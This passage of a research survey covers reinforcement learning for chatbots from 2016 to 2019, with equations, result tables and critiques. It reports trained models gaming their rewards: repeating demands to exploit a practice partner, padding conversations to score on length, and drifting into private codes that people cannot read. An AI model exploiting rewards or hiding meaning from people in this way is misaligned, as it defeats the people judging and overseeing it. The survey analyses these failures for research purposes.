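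They applied the new reward first to the end of the reply, then extended it backwards until it covered every token, as Ranzato and colleagues had done. This kind of schedule, which starts with an easier version of a task and makes it harder, is called a curriculum.

In the third stage, each conversation started with a message from the subtitles, and the two agents then took turns replying. A message like "why?" gives an agent little to respond to, so Li and colleagues took 10 million messages and kept the 0.8 million to which the model was least likely to answer "I don't know what you are talking about".

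Gao and colleagues explain that training with real people would have been too expensive because it takes thousands or tens of thousands of turns. They describe the partner as an ordinary seq2seq model playing the user, while the 2016 paper describes two agents without identifying one as the user.

The objective is the expected total reward over the T turns of a conversation:

$$J_{RL}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} R(a_i, [p_i, q_i])\right]$$

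$$\nabla J_{RL}(\theta) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{T} \nabla \log p(a_i \mid p_i, q_i) \sum_{j=1}^{T} R(a_j, [p_j, q_j])$$

The second sum is the same for every reply. If three replies receive rewards of −0.7, −0.4 and −1.2, each gets a weight of −2.3. A dull third reply therefore counts against the first, which may have led to it. But the first reply's reward also counts towards the third reply's weight, even though the third reply cannot have affected that reward. This makes no difference on average, but it adds noise. If each reply received only the rewards from its own turn onward, the weights would be −2.3, −1.6 and −1.2.

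The formula for this stage also has no baseline, so when the total reward is negative, as it is here, every update makes the sampled replies less likely, even the good ones.

A second curriculum lengthened the conversations from two turns to at most five. Li and colleagues stopped at five because the agents generated five candidate replies at each turn, so the number of possible conversations grew from 25 at two turns to 3,125 at five. According to Gao and colleagues, each parameter update used a single sampled conversation, so training covered only a small part of what the agents could have said.

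### What the training changed

Li and colleagues simulated a conversation from each of 1,000 test messages. Each conversation ran until an agent gave a dull reply or repeated itself, with repetition defined as two successive lines from the same agent sharing more than 80% of their words. They also measured the variety of single replies by the share of words and bigrams that were distinct. A footnote gives the BLEU scores, which cover 2,500 message–reply pairs.

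| | Seq2seq | Mutual information | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in simulated conversation | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Distinct words | .0062 | .011 | .017 |
| Distinct bigrams | .015 | .031 | .041 |
| BLEU | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

Reinforcement learning did best on length and variety but lost some of the BLEU gain from mutual information. Li and colleagues had expected the lower BLEU score because they no longer trained the model to predict what a person wrote.

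They also hired crowd workers to compare the reinforcement learning model with the mutual information model, with three judges for each item. For single replies, the judges compared 500 pairs for overall quality and 500 for how easy they were to answer. For whole conversations, they compared 200 pairs of five-turn conversations between two agents.

| What the judges compared | Reinforcement learning better | Mutual information better | Tie |
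|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Ease of answering a single reply | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a simulated conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Li and colleagues reported that the 40% to 36% lead on single replies was not significant. They had expected this because they trained the model for long-term reward rather than for the next reply.

The trained model may have led on ease of answering partly because, as Li and colleagues noticed, it tended to end its turn with a question. Four of its nine sample replies in the paper contain a question, compared with one of the mutual information model's nine. To "We'd have to talk to him.", the trained model answered "About what?", while the mutual information model said "I mean, he's a good guy". To "What's your full name?", the trained model answered "What's yours?", which is easy to reply to but leaves the question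 unanswered. The mutual information model said "I have no idea."

Li's doctoral dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), includes the instructions for this comparison. The workers saw two exchanges with the same opening line and chose the one whose second line was easier to respond to. They could earn a bonus for agreeing with other workers on the same item, which may have encouraged them to rely on obvious cues such as question marks.

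The 72% to 12% result is the strongest in the paper, and the length test helps explain it. Conversations with the mutual information model broke down after 3.40 turns on average, so many of the five-turn conversations the judges read contained a dull reply or a repetition. The trained model's conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, so they usually had fewer of these problems. This is a real improvement, but the judges were reading conversations between two chatbots, and nobody in the study talked to either model.

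### How much the length test proves

In 2016, Li and colleagues used conversation length only as a test measure and did not reward it directly, although later researchers did. But their rules for ending a conversation closely resemble two of their rewards. The reward for ease of answering lowers the chance that the other agent will give one of eight dull replies, and a conversation ended when an agent gave a reply from a list of eight dull phrases. Li and colleagues do not say whether the two lists are the same. The reward for information flow discourages an agent from repeating its previous line, and a conversation also ended when an agent largely did so. The rise from 3.40 to 4.48 turns therefore shows that training produced much of the behavior it rewarded, but it is weaker evidence that people would want to talk to the chatbot for longer.

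The test's cap on conversation length also affects the result. Li and colleagues kept simulated conversations under eight turns to limit the effect of circular ones, but a circular conversation that triggered neither stopping rule would still reach the cap and count among the longest.

Using a chatbot as the partner is another weakness. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a system for Amazon's Alexa that chose among candidate replies. Its developers considered simulating users from recorded conversations and concluded that predicting what a user will say next is probably as hard as finding a good reply. If the simulated partner is another seq2seq chatbot, it has many of the same faults as the chatbot in training, so a line that gets a lively answer from it may not get one from a person.

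Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, tested the method with people. As a baseline for their own system, they completed an unfinished public implementation of the 2016 method and trained it on 9 million conversations from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese discussion forum. Five native speakers each had 100 conversations with it. The chatbot opened with a line copied from the test data, and the conversation ended when the tester thought it could not go on or when the chatbot repeated itself. These conversations averaged 4.54 turns, and simulated ones averaged 4.36. If a turn is one line by either side, the chatbot usually gave only one or two replies after its opening line.

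In one of these conversations, the chatbot said that soup alone had filled it up, and the tester replied that this would help with losing weight. Two turns later the chatbot said it had to diet, and its next line would have been that it had to diet too. Xu and colleagues report that its conversations quickly fell into loops in simulation. Two copies told each other that they came from Shanghai, and then that they came from Shanghai too.

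Xu and colleagues did not have people talk to an ordinary seq2seq model, so we cannot tell from these lengths whether the reward made conversations longer. They did compare single replies, which three judges rated in 1,000 test conversations as 0 (irrelevant, ungrammatical or senseless), 1 (usable but perhaps not informative) or 2 (relevant, natural and interesting).

| | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 |
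|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq with attention | 47.8% | 47.8% | 4.4% |
| VHRED, trained without reinforcement learning | 34.9% | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, after Li and colleagues | 39.3% | 46.2% | 14.2% |

Reinforcement learning roughly tripled the share of replies with the top rating compared with the seq2seq model. But VHRED, a network that draws a random hidden code for each reply before choosing the words, did even better without any reward. These results come from a reimplementation in another language by researchers with a competing method, so they may understate what the original could do. Still, as in the original, the method beat plain imitation but did not make the chatbot good to talk to.

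For the Chinese version, Xu and colleagues made a new list of eight dull replies, chosen by their frequency in the training data. The list includes "I do not know" and "OK", but also "Are you a man or a woman?", which is easy to answer out of context and is listed only because people on the forum ask it so often. Li and colleagues had criticised earlier systems because people had to redesign the reward for every domain, but this reward also needs a new list for each dataset.

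### Loops that the reward could not detect

Li and colleagues found that the trained model still repeated itself, but in longer cycles. In their printed example, one agent asks the other's name, and the second answers "Daniel." The first asks "How old are you?" and the second answers "Twelve. What's your name?" The first says "Daniel.", and the second asks "How old are you?" The agents have now swapped roles, and the same three lines keep repeating.

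The information flow reward cannot detect this loop because it compares an agent's line only with that agent's previous line, and here those two always differ. The test for ending a conversation makes the same comparison, so the loop would presumably have run to the cap.

Such loops are hard to escape because an agent sees only the last two lines of the conversation. With beam search, the same two lines always produce the same reply, so once a pair of lines recurs, the conversation repeats forever. Li and colleagues also blamed the limited history. A reward that compared each line with everything the agent had said before would detect the loop, but a policy given only two lines could not learn to avoid it.

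*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that even with much larger models and much longer memories, many conversations between two models became repetitive after some steps and stayed that way. It suggests, among other things, fine-tuning with a penalty for repetition or a measure of novelty, like the information flow reward. The models could write only 50 tokens per turn in that experiment, and conversations with longer turns might go differently.

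*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes more polite loops that a 2016 list of dull phrases would not have detected. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, discussing mobile phones in schools, ended up exchanging near-identical paraphrases of a passage about responsible citizenship. Two copies of GPT-4o mini, discussing medical marijuana, ended up praising each other's commitment while adding less and less.

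### The limits of a hand-written formula

The trained model also sometimes drifted to a less relevant subject. Li and colleagues saw this as a trade-off within the reward, since one term rewards saying something new and another rewards staying close to what came before. Raising the weight on coherence would keep the agents on the subject but make them more likely to repeat themselves. The best balance probably varies between conversations and even between turns, but the weights are fixed.

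Li and colleagues attributed this to a more basic problem, that a hand-written reward cannot cover everything important in a good conversation. The three formulas do not measure whether a statement is true, whether it is kind, or whether it contradicts something the agent said earlier. An agent could say it was 16 and ten lines later say it was 40 without any reduction in its reward.

They thought the reward should ideally come from people. *Teaching Machines to Converse* adds that this would be costly and hard to scale, and proposes training a second network to replace the human evaluators.

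## Rewards from discriminators and user ratings (2016–2018)

In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017), Li, Monroe and colleagues replaced the three reward formulas with a classifier trained to tell human replies from machine ones. They reasoned that if nobody could distinguish a chatbot's replies from a person's, there would be no need to list what makes a reply good. Other groups collected judgements directly from people, first from paid workers and then from users of Amazon's Alexa.

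### A classifier as the judge

The method comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which had worked well for images. A generator produces examples, a discriminator estimates whether each example is real or generated, and the two train against each other. Here the generator is a seq2seq chatbot. The discriminator reads the last two lines of a conversation, x, together with a reply y, and outputs Q₊(x, y), the probability that a person wrote the reply. The chatbot's objective is to make this probability high on average:

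$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[\,Q_+(x, y)\,\right]$$

The discriminator's gradient cannot pass back through a choice of words as it can through an image, so Li and colleagues trained the chatbot with REINFORCE, using Q₊ as the reward. In each round, the discriminator trains five times on human replies and the chatbot's current replies, and then the chatbot trains once. Unlike the fixed reward formulas of 2016, this reward changes during training.

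Because REINFORCE weights all the words of a reply alike, answering "What's your name?" with "I don't know" counts against "I" as much as against "know", although "I am John" begins the same way. Li and colleagues therefore scored the reply after every word. To score "I don't", the chatbot completes the sentence five times by sampling, and the average of the discriminator's five scores becomes the reward for the latest word. If Y_t is the reply up to word t and b is a baseline from another network, the gradient is

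$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \sum_t \big(Q_+(x, Y_t) - b(x, Y_t)\big)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, Y_{t-1})$$

Scoring a 20-word reply by sampling requires generating 100 extra sentences, and one batch of 128 examples took about a minute on a single graphics processor. Li and colleagues also tried training the discriminator on unfinished sentences so that it could score them directly. This was much faster but made the discriminator less accurate. The sampling method worked better when there was enough time to run it.

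Training on this reward alone failed. After a few hours the chatbot's perplexity rose sharply, even though it had started from a pretrained model. Li and colleagues attributed this to the chatbot being trained only on scores for its own replies, never on human replies. If it happens to get worse for a few batches, the discriminator recognises all its replies as machine-generated and gives them low scores. These scores indicate that the replies are bad but provide no example of a better one, and the chatbot is very unlikely to sample one by chance. Li and colleagues therefore followed each REINFORCE update with an update on the human reply, weighted as if it had earned a reward of 1, which is ordinary maximum likelihood training.

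### What the classifier's reward achieved

Li and colleagues tested the result by training a separate evaluator to tell machine replies from human ones and measuring how often it was wrong. An error rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The researchers also measured how easily a classifier could distinguish the model's replies from random human lines, because a model that ignores the message can also fool an evaluator.

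| Method | Evaluator wrong | Replies told apart from random lines |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq, beam search | 3.7% | 94.2% |
| Mutual information, reranking | 7.3% | 95.3% |
| Seq2seq, sampling | 37.2% | 67.9% |
| Adversarial, one reward per reply | 8.0% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial, reward for every word | 9.8% | 95.2% |

Sampling did far better than adversarial training on the first measure, but many of its replies were incoherent or irrelevant, which explains its low score on the second. The evaluator still identified the best adversarial model's replies as machine-generated about nine times in ten. The differences among the methods other than sampling are small compared with the evaluator's errors. In four checks where Li and colleagues knew the right score in advance, the evaluator was off by 0.19 on average.

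Human judges were much more favourable, preferring the adversarial model to mutual information reranking by 62% to 18% for single replies and by 72% to 10% for simulated three-turn conversations. The 2016 rewards had produced no significant gain on single replies, and Li and colleagues concluded that the discriminator's reward is more general, but they did not compare the two reinforcement learning models directly. They saw no clear improvement when they tried the method on machine translation.

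### Two attempts to improve the reward

Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, pointed out that dullness is two problems. A chatbot that varies between "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue" is diverse but uninformative, while one that always says "I like music" is informative but not diverse. They used a discriminator for diversity and mutual information for informativeness. The mutual information between message S and reply T is hard to compute, because it requires the true probability p(S|T) of the message given the chatbot's reply. But any approximate model q can stand in for p, since a wrong model can only lower the average:

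$$I(S;T) = H(S) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(S \mid T)\right] \;\geq\; H(S) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(S \mid T)\right]$$

H(S), the entropy of the messages, does not depend on the chatbot, so raising the last term raises a lower bound on the mutual information. In practice, log q(S|T) is used as a REINFORCE reward, which is higher when a backward model assigns the original message a higher probability given the reply. The 2016 reward had a similar term but used a fixed backward model, whereas here the backward model is trained together with the chatbot.

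Zhang and colleagues also reduced the noise from the discriminator's reward. Their chatbot draws one random vector at the start and then picks words deterministically. It uses a smooth approximation to choosing the top-scoring word, so the discriminator's gradient can pass through to the chatbot. The fullest version of the system also trains the backward model against the discriminator.

On Reddit conversations, this version raised the share of distinct bigrams from 15.3% for seq2seq to 22.0%, compared with 61.6% for people. Seven judges compared the systems' replies to each of 600 messages. They found the full system's replies more informative than those from mutual information reranking 51.6% of the time, a tiny but statistically significant lead, and about equally relevant. With the discriminator alone, replies were judged more informative 49.5% of the time, no better than reranking. The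 judges preferred human replies to the full system's in 61.5% of comparisons.

Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018), in *Dialogue Generation*, objected that a discriminator's reward can be sparse and unstable, and that nothing in the 2017 method stops a chatbot from learning to give the same reply to every message. They first added an entropy bonus of −λ log π to the reward for each word, where π is the probability the chatbot gave that word. With λ = 0.1, the bonus is 0.46 for a word chosen with probability 0.01 and almost nothing for a near-certain word, which discourages the chatbot from becoming too sure of a few phrases.

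Their second model also used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The model assumes people talk as if following an unknown reward, so that a conversation's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. Training raises the reward of human conversations and lowers that of generated ones. The reward network scores each word in its context, whereas the 2017 discriminator scored the whole reply.

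Annotators rated replies to film dialogue as 0 (unusable), 1 (usable but generic) or 2 (good).

| Model | Mean score | Rated 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq | 0.40 | 69% |
| Adversarial, after the 2017 method | 0.39 | 70% |
| VHRED | 0.49 | 63% |
| Adversarial with entropy bonus | 0.53 | 59% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.54 | 59% |

In direct comparisons, the inverse reinforcement learning model beat the 2017 method 47% to 28%. Most of the gain in the ratings came from the entropy bonus, since the learned reward added only 0.01. In the second row, the 2017 method did no better than plain imitation, and one of its sample replies broke down into repeating the word "you". These results suggest that the method is hard to reproduce, but they do not overturn the 62% to 18% result, because they come from a rival group's version trained on only 157,000 short dialogues, and agreement between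 annotators was low.

### Resemblance to people as a goal

Research on text generation outside dialogue ran into similar trouble. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) found that a maximum likelihood model produced better text than several adversarial methods when its sampling "temperature" was lowered, which concentrates probability on the likelier words. According to *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), instability and noisy gradients had led earlier researchers to rely on maximum likelihood pretraining. In *ColdGANs* (2020), Scialom, Dray and colleagues blamed ordinary sampling for the instability and reduced it by sampling more cautiously. Their GANs then compared well with maximum likelihood.

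The goal of adversarial training is itself a harder problem for dialogue. If the training succeeded completely, the chatbot would give each reply as often as people do, which is also the result of perfect maximum likelihood training. People are sometimes rude, evasive or boring, and a discriminator isn't trained to penalize any of that. Its input is also only two lines of context and one reply, so it cannot reward a reply for how it affects the rest of the conversation. A person judging a reply can consider both these faults and that effect.

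### Learning from a teacher's answers

*Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways for a question-answering program to learn from a teacher who asks questions and responds to its answers. Reward-based imitation trains only on answers that earned a reward, with some random answers mixed in for exploration. REINFORCE uses the reward of 1 or 0 directly. Forward prediction ignores rewards and trains the program to predict the teacher's response to a given answer, such as "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton". To predict this well, the program has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

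In simulation, reward-based imitation and REINFORCE did about equally well. Forward prediction was often excellent but unstable. Over six rounds of collecting data and retraining, its accuracy on one task was 99%, 96%, 100%, 30%, 100%, and 29%. Once the program was nearly always right, it received almost no corrections and learned to predict the same response to everything. Balancing the kinds of feedback in the training data fixed the problem.

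Li and colleagues then trained a program on 1,000 questions about films, had it answer 10,000 more, and paid crowd workers to write responses to its answers. Reward-based imitation reached 37.5% accuracy on new questions when every correct answer earned a reward. Forward prediction reached 35.8% from the written responses alone, and the two methods together reached 44.1%. The combination still reached 43.1% without numerical rewards, so most of the gain came from what people wrote. This is good evidence that a program can learn from ordinary replies, though the questions had known correct answers. The rewards came from those answers rather than from the workers, and the human experiment covered only one round of learning.

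### Choosing among candidate replies

The Alexa Prize, a university competition that Amazon announced in 2016, gave researchers access to real users in open conversation. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* describes MILABOT, the Montreal team's entry. It had 22 response models, including hand-written templates, neural networks that retrieved or generated replies, and Amazon's question-answering service Evi. When a user said "Yes, I have two rabbits", the candidate replies included "bye doggie" and a fact about the names for male and female rabbits. MILABOT chose "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits."

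The team used reinforcement learning only to train the policy that chooses among candidate replies. A neural network scored each candidate using 1,458 features of the conversation and the reply, such as shared words and whether the reply was generic. The team first trained the network with supervised learning on 199,678 crowd workers' ratings of single replies, on a scale from 1 to 5. The workers tended to overrate generic replies, which are acceptable once but tiresome when repeated, so the team lowered some of those ratings by hand. The resulting policy's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with ratings not used in training.

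Alexa users could also rate a whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. The team tried to learn a reward from these ratings, but the predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the real scores. A single misheard sentence or the user's mood could ruin a rating.

The team then trained two reinforcement learning policies, both starting from the supervised one. The first used a version of REINFORCE on a few thousand recorded conversations. Because an older policy had chosen the recorded replies, each update carries a correction:

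$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}\, r_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here h_t is the conversation so far and a_t is the chosen reply. If the new policy would choose a reply with probability 0.6 and the old one chose it with probability 0.3, the update is doubled. The reward r_t is the user's final rating divided by the number of turns, or zero if the user's next line was negative in tone. Setting the reward to zero after a negative line is an early use of users' reactions as a reward.

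The second policy was trained with Q-learning in a simulator that reduced a conversation to 60 states, which combined ten types of user utterance, three levels of sentiment and whether the user's line was generic. The simulator predicted the next state and then drew a recorded conversation that matched it, so it did not have to write the user's lines. The reward for each reply came from the model of the crowd workers' ratings.

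The team assigned Alexa users to policies at random in three experiments in the summer of 2017.

| Policy | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule (Evi, otherwise a template) | 2.86 | – | – |
| Supervised, crowd ratings | 2.80 | – | – |
| REINFORCE on recorded conversations | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| Q-learning in the simulator | 3.15 | 2.92 | 3.06 |

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar et al., 2018) highlights a policy with an average user rating of 3.15, significantly better than the other policies in the first test. The average was 2.92 for all teams in the semi-finals and 3.31 for the finalists. The policy lost its lead in the second test, which the team suggested had reached fewer children and more users who had already tried rival chatbots. Neither later test found a significant difference between the two policies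 compared. Only the first test included policies without reinforcement learning, with about 200 users per policy, so the evidence that reinforcement learning helped at all comes largely from that test.

The REINFORCE policy favoured safe, generic template replies, while the Q-learning policy more often chose riskier ones, such as a news comment or a search result. In the first test, REINFORCE produced the longest conversations, at 37.5 lines against 30.3 for Q-learning, but scored no higher than the hand-written rule. The team suspected that some of the extra lines came from frustrated users repeating themselves. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018), however, reports that a ranker trained on conversation length did better than one trained on ratings, given more data, when judged by users' explicit positive feedback.

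Choosing among candidate replies protects the chatbot from language drift, in which a model loses normal human language as reinforcement learning raises its reward. The policy only selects a reply, and the candidates are written by people or by models that this training does not change. But the chatbot cannot say anything that none of the 22 models has proposed, and it has to pick a reply even when every candidate is bad. Crowd workers rated about 46% of the supervised policy's choices poor or very poor, and neither reinforcement learning policy did noticeably better in the team's offline test on the same ratings.

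## Choosing a dialogue act or latent action instead of each word (2017–2019)

A chatbot that writes its own replies lacks MILABOT's protection against language drift. In 2017 several groups found that word-level reinforcement learning, in which every generated token is an action, could raise the reward while making the language much worse. Over the next two years, researchers tried using reinforcement learning only to choose what kind of reply to give, leaving the wording to a part of the model that it did not update.

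### Bots that drifted away from English

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained bots to bargain over books, hats and balls. Two players see the same five to seven items and have to agree how to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and scores the value of what they get. If the players fail to agree, both score 0. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a seq2seq model to imitate them. They then had the model practise against a copy of itself, using REINFORCE with the final score as the reward.

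When the researchers updated both copies, the bots' messages diverged from human language. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduces an example from The Atlantic, in which one bot repeats that line while the other answers with strings of "i" and full stops. Facebook told the magazine that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained in The Independent that bots can invent codewords. For example, a bot that says "the" five times might mean that it wants five copies of an item. A deal earned the same points in broken English as in good English, as long as the partner understood, and the partner was learning the same code.

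*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) studied bots that started with no English. One bot saw an object with a colour, a style and a shape, and the other had to learn two of these by exchanging symbols with it. With 64 symbols each, the bots earned nearly perfect rewards in training, but the answering bot mostly ignored the questions and sent a code that stood for the whole object. This code worked poorly for new objects, on which the bots succeeded 25.6% of the time. The bots gave each symbol a consistent meaning, such as "blue", only after the researchers cut the vocabularies to three and four symbols and removed the answering bot's memory.

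Lewis and colleagues used two stopgaps. They froze the practice partner so that it still understood only ordinary English, and they made one supervised update on human negotiations after every four reinforcement learning updates. The trained model's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and all the models could converse with people. The table gives average points per negotiation, with the partner's points in parentheses. With "planning", the program samples 10 possible messages, simulates the rest of the negotiation after each, and sends the one with the best average outcome.

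| Model | Against the imitation model | Against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 (5.5) | 4.7 (5.8) | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 (4.2) | 4.3 (5.0) | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 (5.1) | 5.2 (5.4) | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 (4.2) | 4.6 (4.2) | 57.2% |

Lewis and colleagues concluded that pursuing the goal beat imitation with people as well as with bots. This is true of completed deals, where the model with both methods averaged 8.0 points against 6.2 for imitation, but over all negotiations with people, both models trained by reinforcement learning scored slightly below the imitation model. They tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The simulated partner gave in, but people often walked away and took 0 points. The bots' language stayed readable, but they had learned to exploit the partner they practised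 with.

Two bots can learn together without drifting away from human language. In *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) had one bot question another about a hidden picture for ten rounds and then identify it. They first trained both bots on human conversations about pictures. Then they used reinforcement learning for the last round and supervised training for the other nine, extending reinforcement learning back by one round per epoch until it covered the whole conversation. When people read the bots' dialogues and ranked 16 pictures, they gave the right one an average rank of 2.73, compared with 3.70 before this training, so the bots were still using words people understood. The larger dataset, with 680,000 question–answer pairs, may also have helped.

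### What drift costs and what it gains

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, linked two translation models to measure drift precisely. One translated French into English, and the other translated that English into German. They trained the French–English model with REINFORCE, using as its reward the log-probability that the English–German model gave to the correct German sentence. They trained the English–German model at the same time by maximum likelihood. The BLEU score of the English measures how far it had drifted.

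| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the joint task | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| English–German model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a language-model reward | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, with language-model and picture rewards | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With the task reward alone, the English lost more than half its score. The German gained 8.21 points, but 6.07 of these were available without touching the French–English model, so the drift itself bought only about two points. Adding a reward for English that an ordinary language model finds probable recovered most of the loss and improved the German too. (A penalty for KL divergence from the pretrained model has a similar purpose.)

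A language-model reward measures only whether a sentence looks like English. Lee and colleagues give the example of a bot that has to report two elephants and a lion but sends a sentence defining democracy. The sentence is good English, and it would work as a code if the partner learned it. They therefore also rewarded English sentences that matched a picture of the scene, which brought a further small gain in both languages.

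Other groups tried to limit drift without a separate judge of the language. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeatedly copied a pretrained "student" model, trained the copy on the task, and had the student imitate the copy's output. They report less drift and better task results. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) sampled sentences from a general language model and reranked them for the task. In tests with people, this worked better than the other methods they compared.

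### One reward for hundreds of words

Word-level training has a second weakness, which affects even a model that stays fluent. The reward often arrives only when the conversation ends, and the training has to divide the credit among all the words. As Facebook's *Deal or no deal*, the company's post on the bargaining bots, explains, the reward went back through every word the agent had produced. If a conversation has T replies and reply t has U_t words, the gradient is

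$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j=1}^{U_t} R_{tj}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(w_{tj} \mid w_{t,<j}, c_t)\right]$$

Here w_tj is word j of reply t, c_t is the conversation up to that point, and R_tj is the return credited to the word.

Suppose a chatbot gives ten replies of 15 words each, and the conversation goes well because the fourth reply asked a question. REINFORCE then makes all 150 word choices more probable, each made from a vocabulary of thousands. If one action per reply decided what that reply should do, REINFORCE would have only ten choices to reinforce, and none of them would be about grammar.

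Discounting does not solve this problem, because an opening demand can shape the rest of a negotiation but its words get little credit. Lewis and colleagues gave more credit to words near the end, with a discount factor of 0.95 for each token. In a 50-word negotiation, about the average length between people in their data, the first word gets 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8%, of the credit of the last one.

Das and colleagues found that one reward for the whole dialogue did not separate good exchanges from bad ones, so they rewarded each round by how much closer it brought the guess to the true picture. Few conversations allow such a measurement, and open-domain dialogue has no true picture to compare a guess with.

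### Seven kinds of reply

Xu and colleagues built a system that chooses among seven dialogue acts, which are labels for what a reply does. Six of the acts cover statements, questions and answers, each of which can either keep to the current subject or switch to a new one. The seventh covers greetings, thanks and the like. The researchers reimplemented the 2016 method as a baseline.

Three people labelled 500 conversations from Baidu Tieba with these acts. Speakers changed the subject at least once in 78.2% of the conversations and stayed on one subject for 3.39 turns on average. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels and used it to tag 9 million conversations. The classifier labelled 70.1% of held-out lines correctly, so the tags contain many errors.

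The chatbot's policy network reads the conversation and the dialogue acts so far and gives a probability to each act. A seq2seq generator then receives the last two lines, with the chosen act attached as a special word, and writes the reply. Both networks first learn by imitation. During reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues changed only the policy network, partly for speed and partly to keep the replies from diverging from human language.

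Two copies talk to each other for up to 20 turns, and the reward for choosing act a_i in state s_i is

$$r(a_i, s_i) = 0.67\, \mathbb{E}[\text{len}(a_i, s_i)] + 0.33\, \mathbb{E}[\text{rel}(a_i, s_i)]$$

The first term is the expected length of the conversation in turns, and the second is the expected relevance of its replies. The program estimates both by simulating ten continuations after the act and averaging the results. A separate network, trained to recognise which reply belongs to a conversation, scores relevance. A continuation ends early if an agent nearly repeats its previous line or if three lines in a row are nearly the same. Lines count as nearly the same when the cosine between their encoder vectors is above 0.9.

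Length affects the reward far more than relevance does, beyond the two-to-one ratio of their weights. If relevance lies between 0 and 1, as the output of such a network usually does, going from a completely irrelevant conversation to a perfectly relevant one adds 0.33 to the reward, while one extra turn adds 0.67. For example, a hypothetical conversation of 8 turns with a relevance of 0.6 receives 5.36 + 0.20 = 5.56, while one of 10 turns with a relevance of 0.3 receives 6.70 + 0.10 = 6.80.

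Xu and colleagues tested the system and the reimplemented 2016 method in the same way. Judges rated single replies from 0 (irrelevant or senseless) to 2 (relevant and interesting), and testers talked to each chatbot.

| | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Turns, two bots | Turns, with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method, reimplemented | 39.3% | 46.2% | 14.2% | 4.36 | 4.54 |
| Dialogue acts, imitation only | 27.9% | 47.5% | 24.4% | 7.36 | 5.24 |
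| Dialogue acts, reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 38.6% | 27.3% | 7.87 | 5.58 |

The dialogue acts contributed more than reinforcement learning, accounting for about two thirds of the extra turns in conversations with people and most of the rise in top ratings. Adding reinforcement learning produced more very good replies but also more senseless ones, and the average rating fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.93.

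After reinforcement learning, the policy changed the subject more often, and the share of simulated conversations with at least one change rose from 65.4% to 94.4%. Conversations with a change of subject became slightly shorter on average, falling from 8.66 turns to 8.18, while those without one fell from 4.78 to 2.67. The overall average rose only because nearly all conversations now included a change of subject, and these were longer than the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy sacrificed some relevance in the current turn to benefit later ones.

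The habit sometimes helped the conversation. When someone turned down lunch because they were on holiday, the ordinary seq2seq model answered "I think so", while the trained system asked about their holiday plans. Reinforcement learning could change only the choice among seven acts, so the policy's worst possible error was picking the wrong kind of reply. The generator's parameters stayed fixed, so training could not lead it to develop a private code or repeat the same word over and over.

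Developers can also see why the chatbot said something and can choose a different act by hand. But people had to design and label the seven acts, and a policy that chooses only an act, such as "ask a question on a new subject", cannot choose what to ask.

### Letting the model find its own actions

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, replaced the hand-made acts with a latent action, a hidden code that the model learns from recorded dialogues. They call the method LaRL, for latent action reinforcement learning. An encoder reads the context c and chooses a code z, and a decoder turns z into the reply x. The probability of a reply is a sum over all the codes that could produce it:

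$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(x \mid z, c)\, p(z \mid c) = \sum_z p(x \mid z)\, p(z \mid c)$$

The second step assumes that the decoder needs nothing from the context except the code. Zhao and colleagues abbreviate this as p(x|c) = p(x|z)p(z|c).

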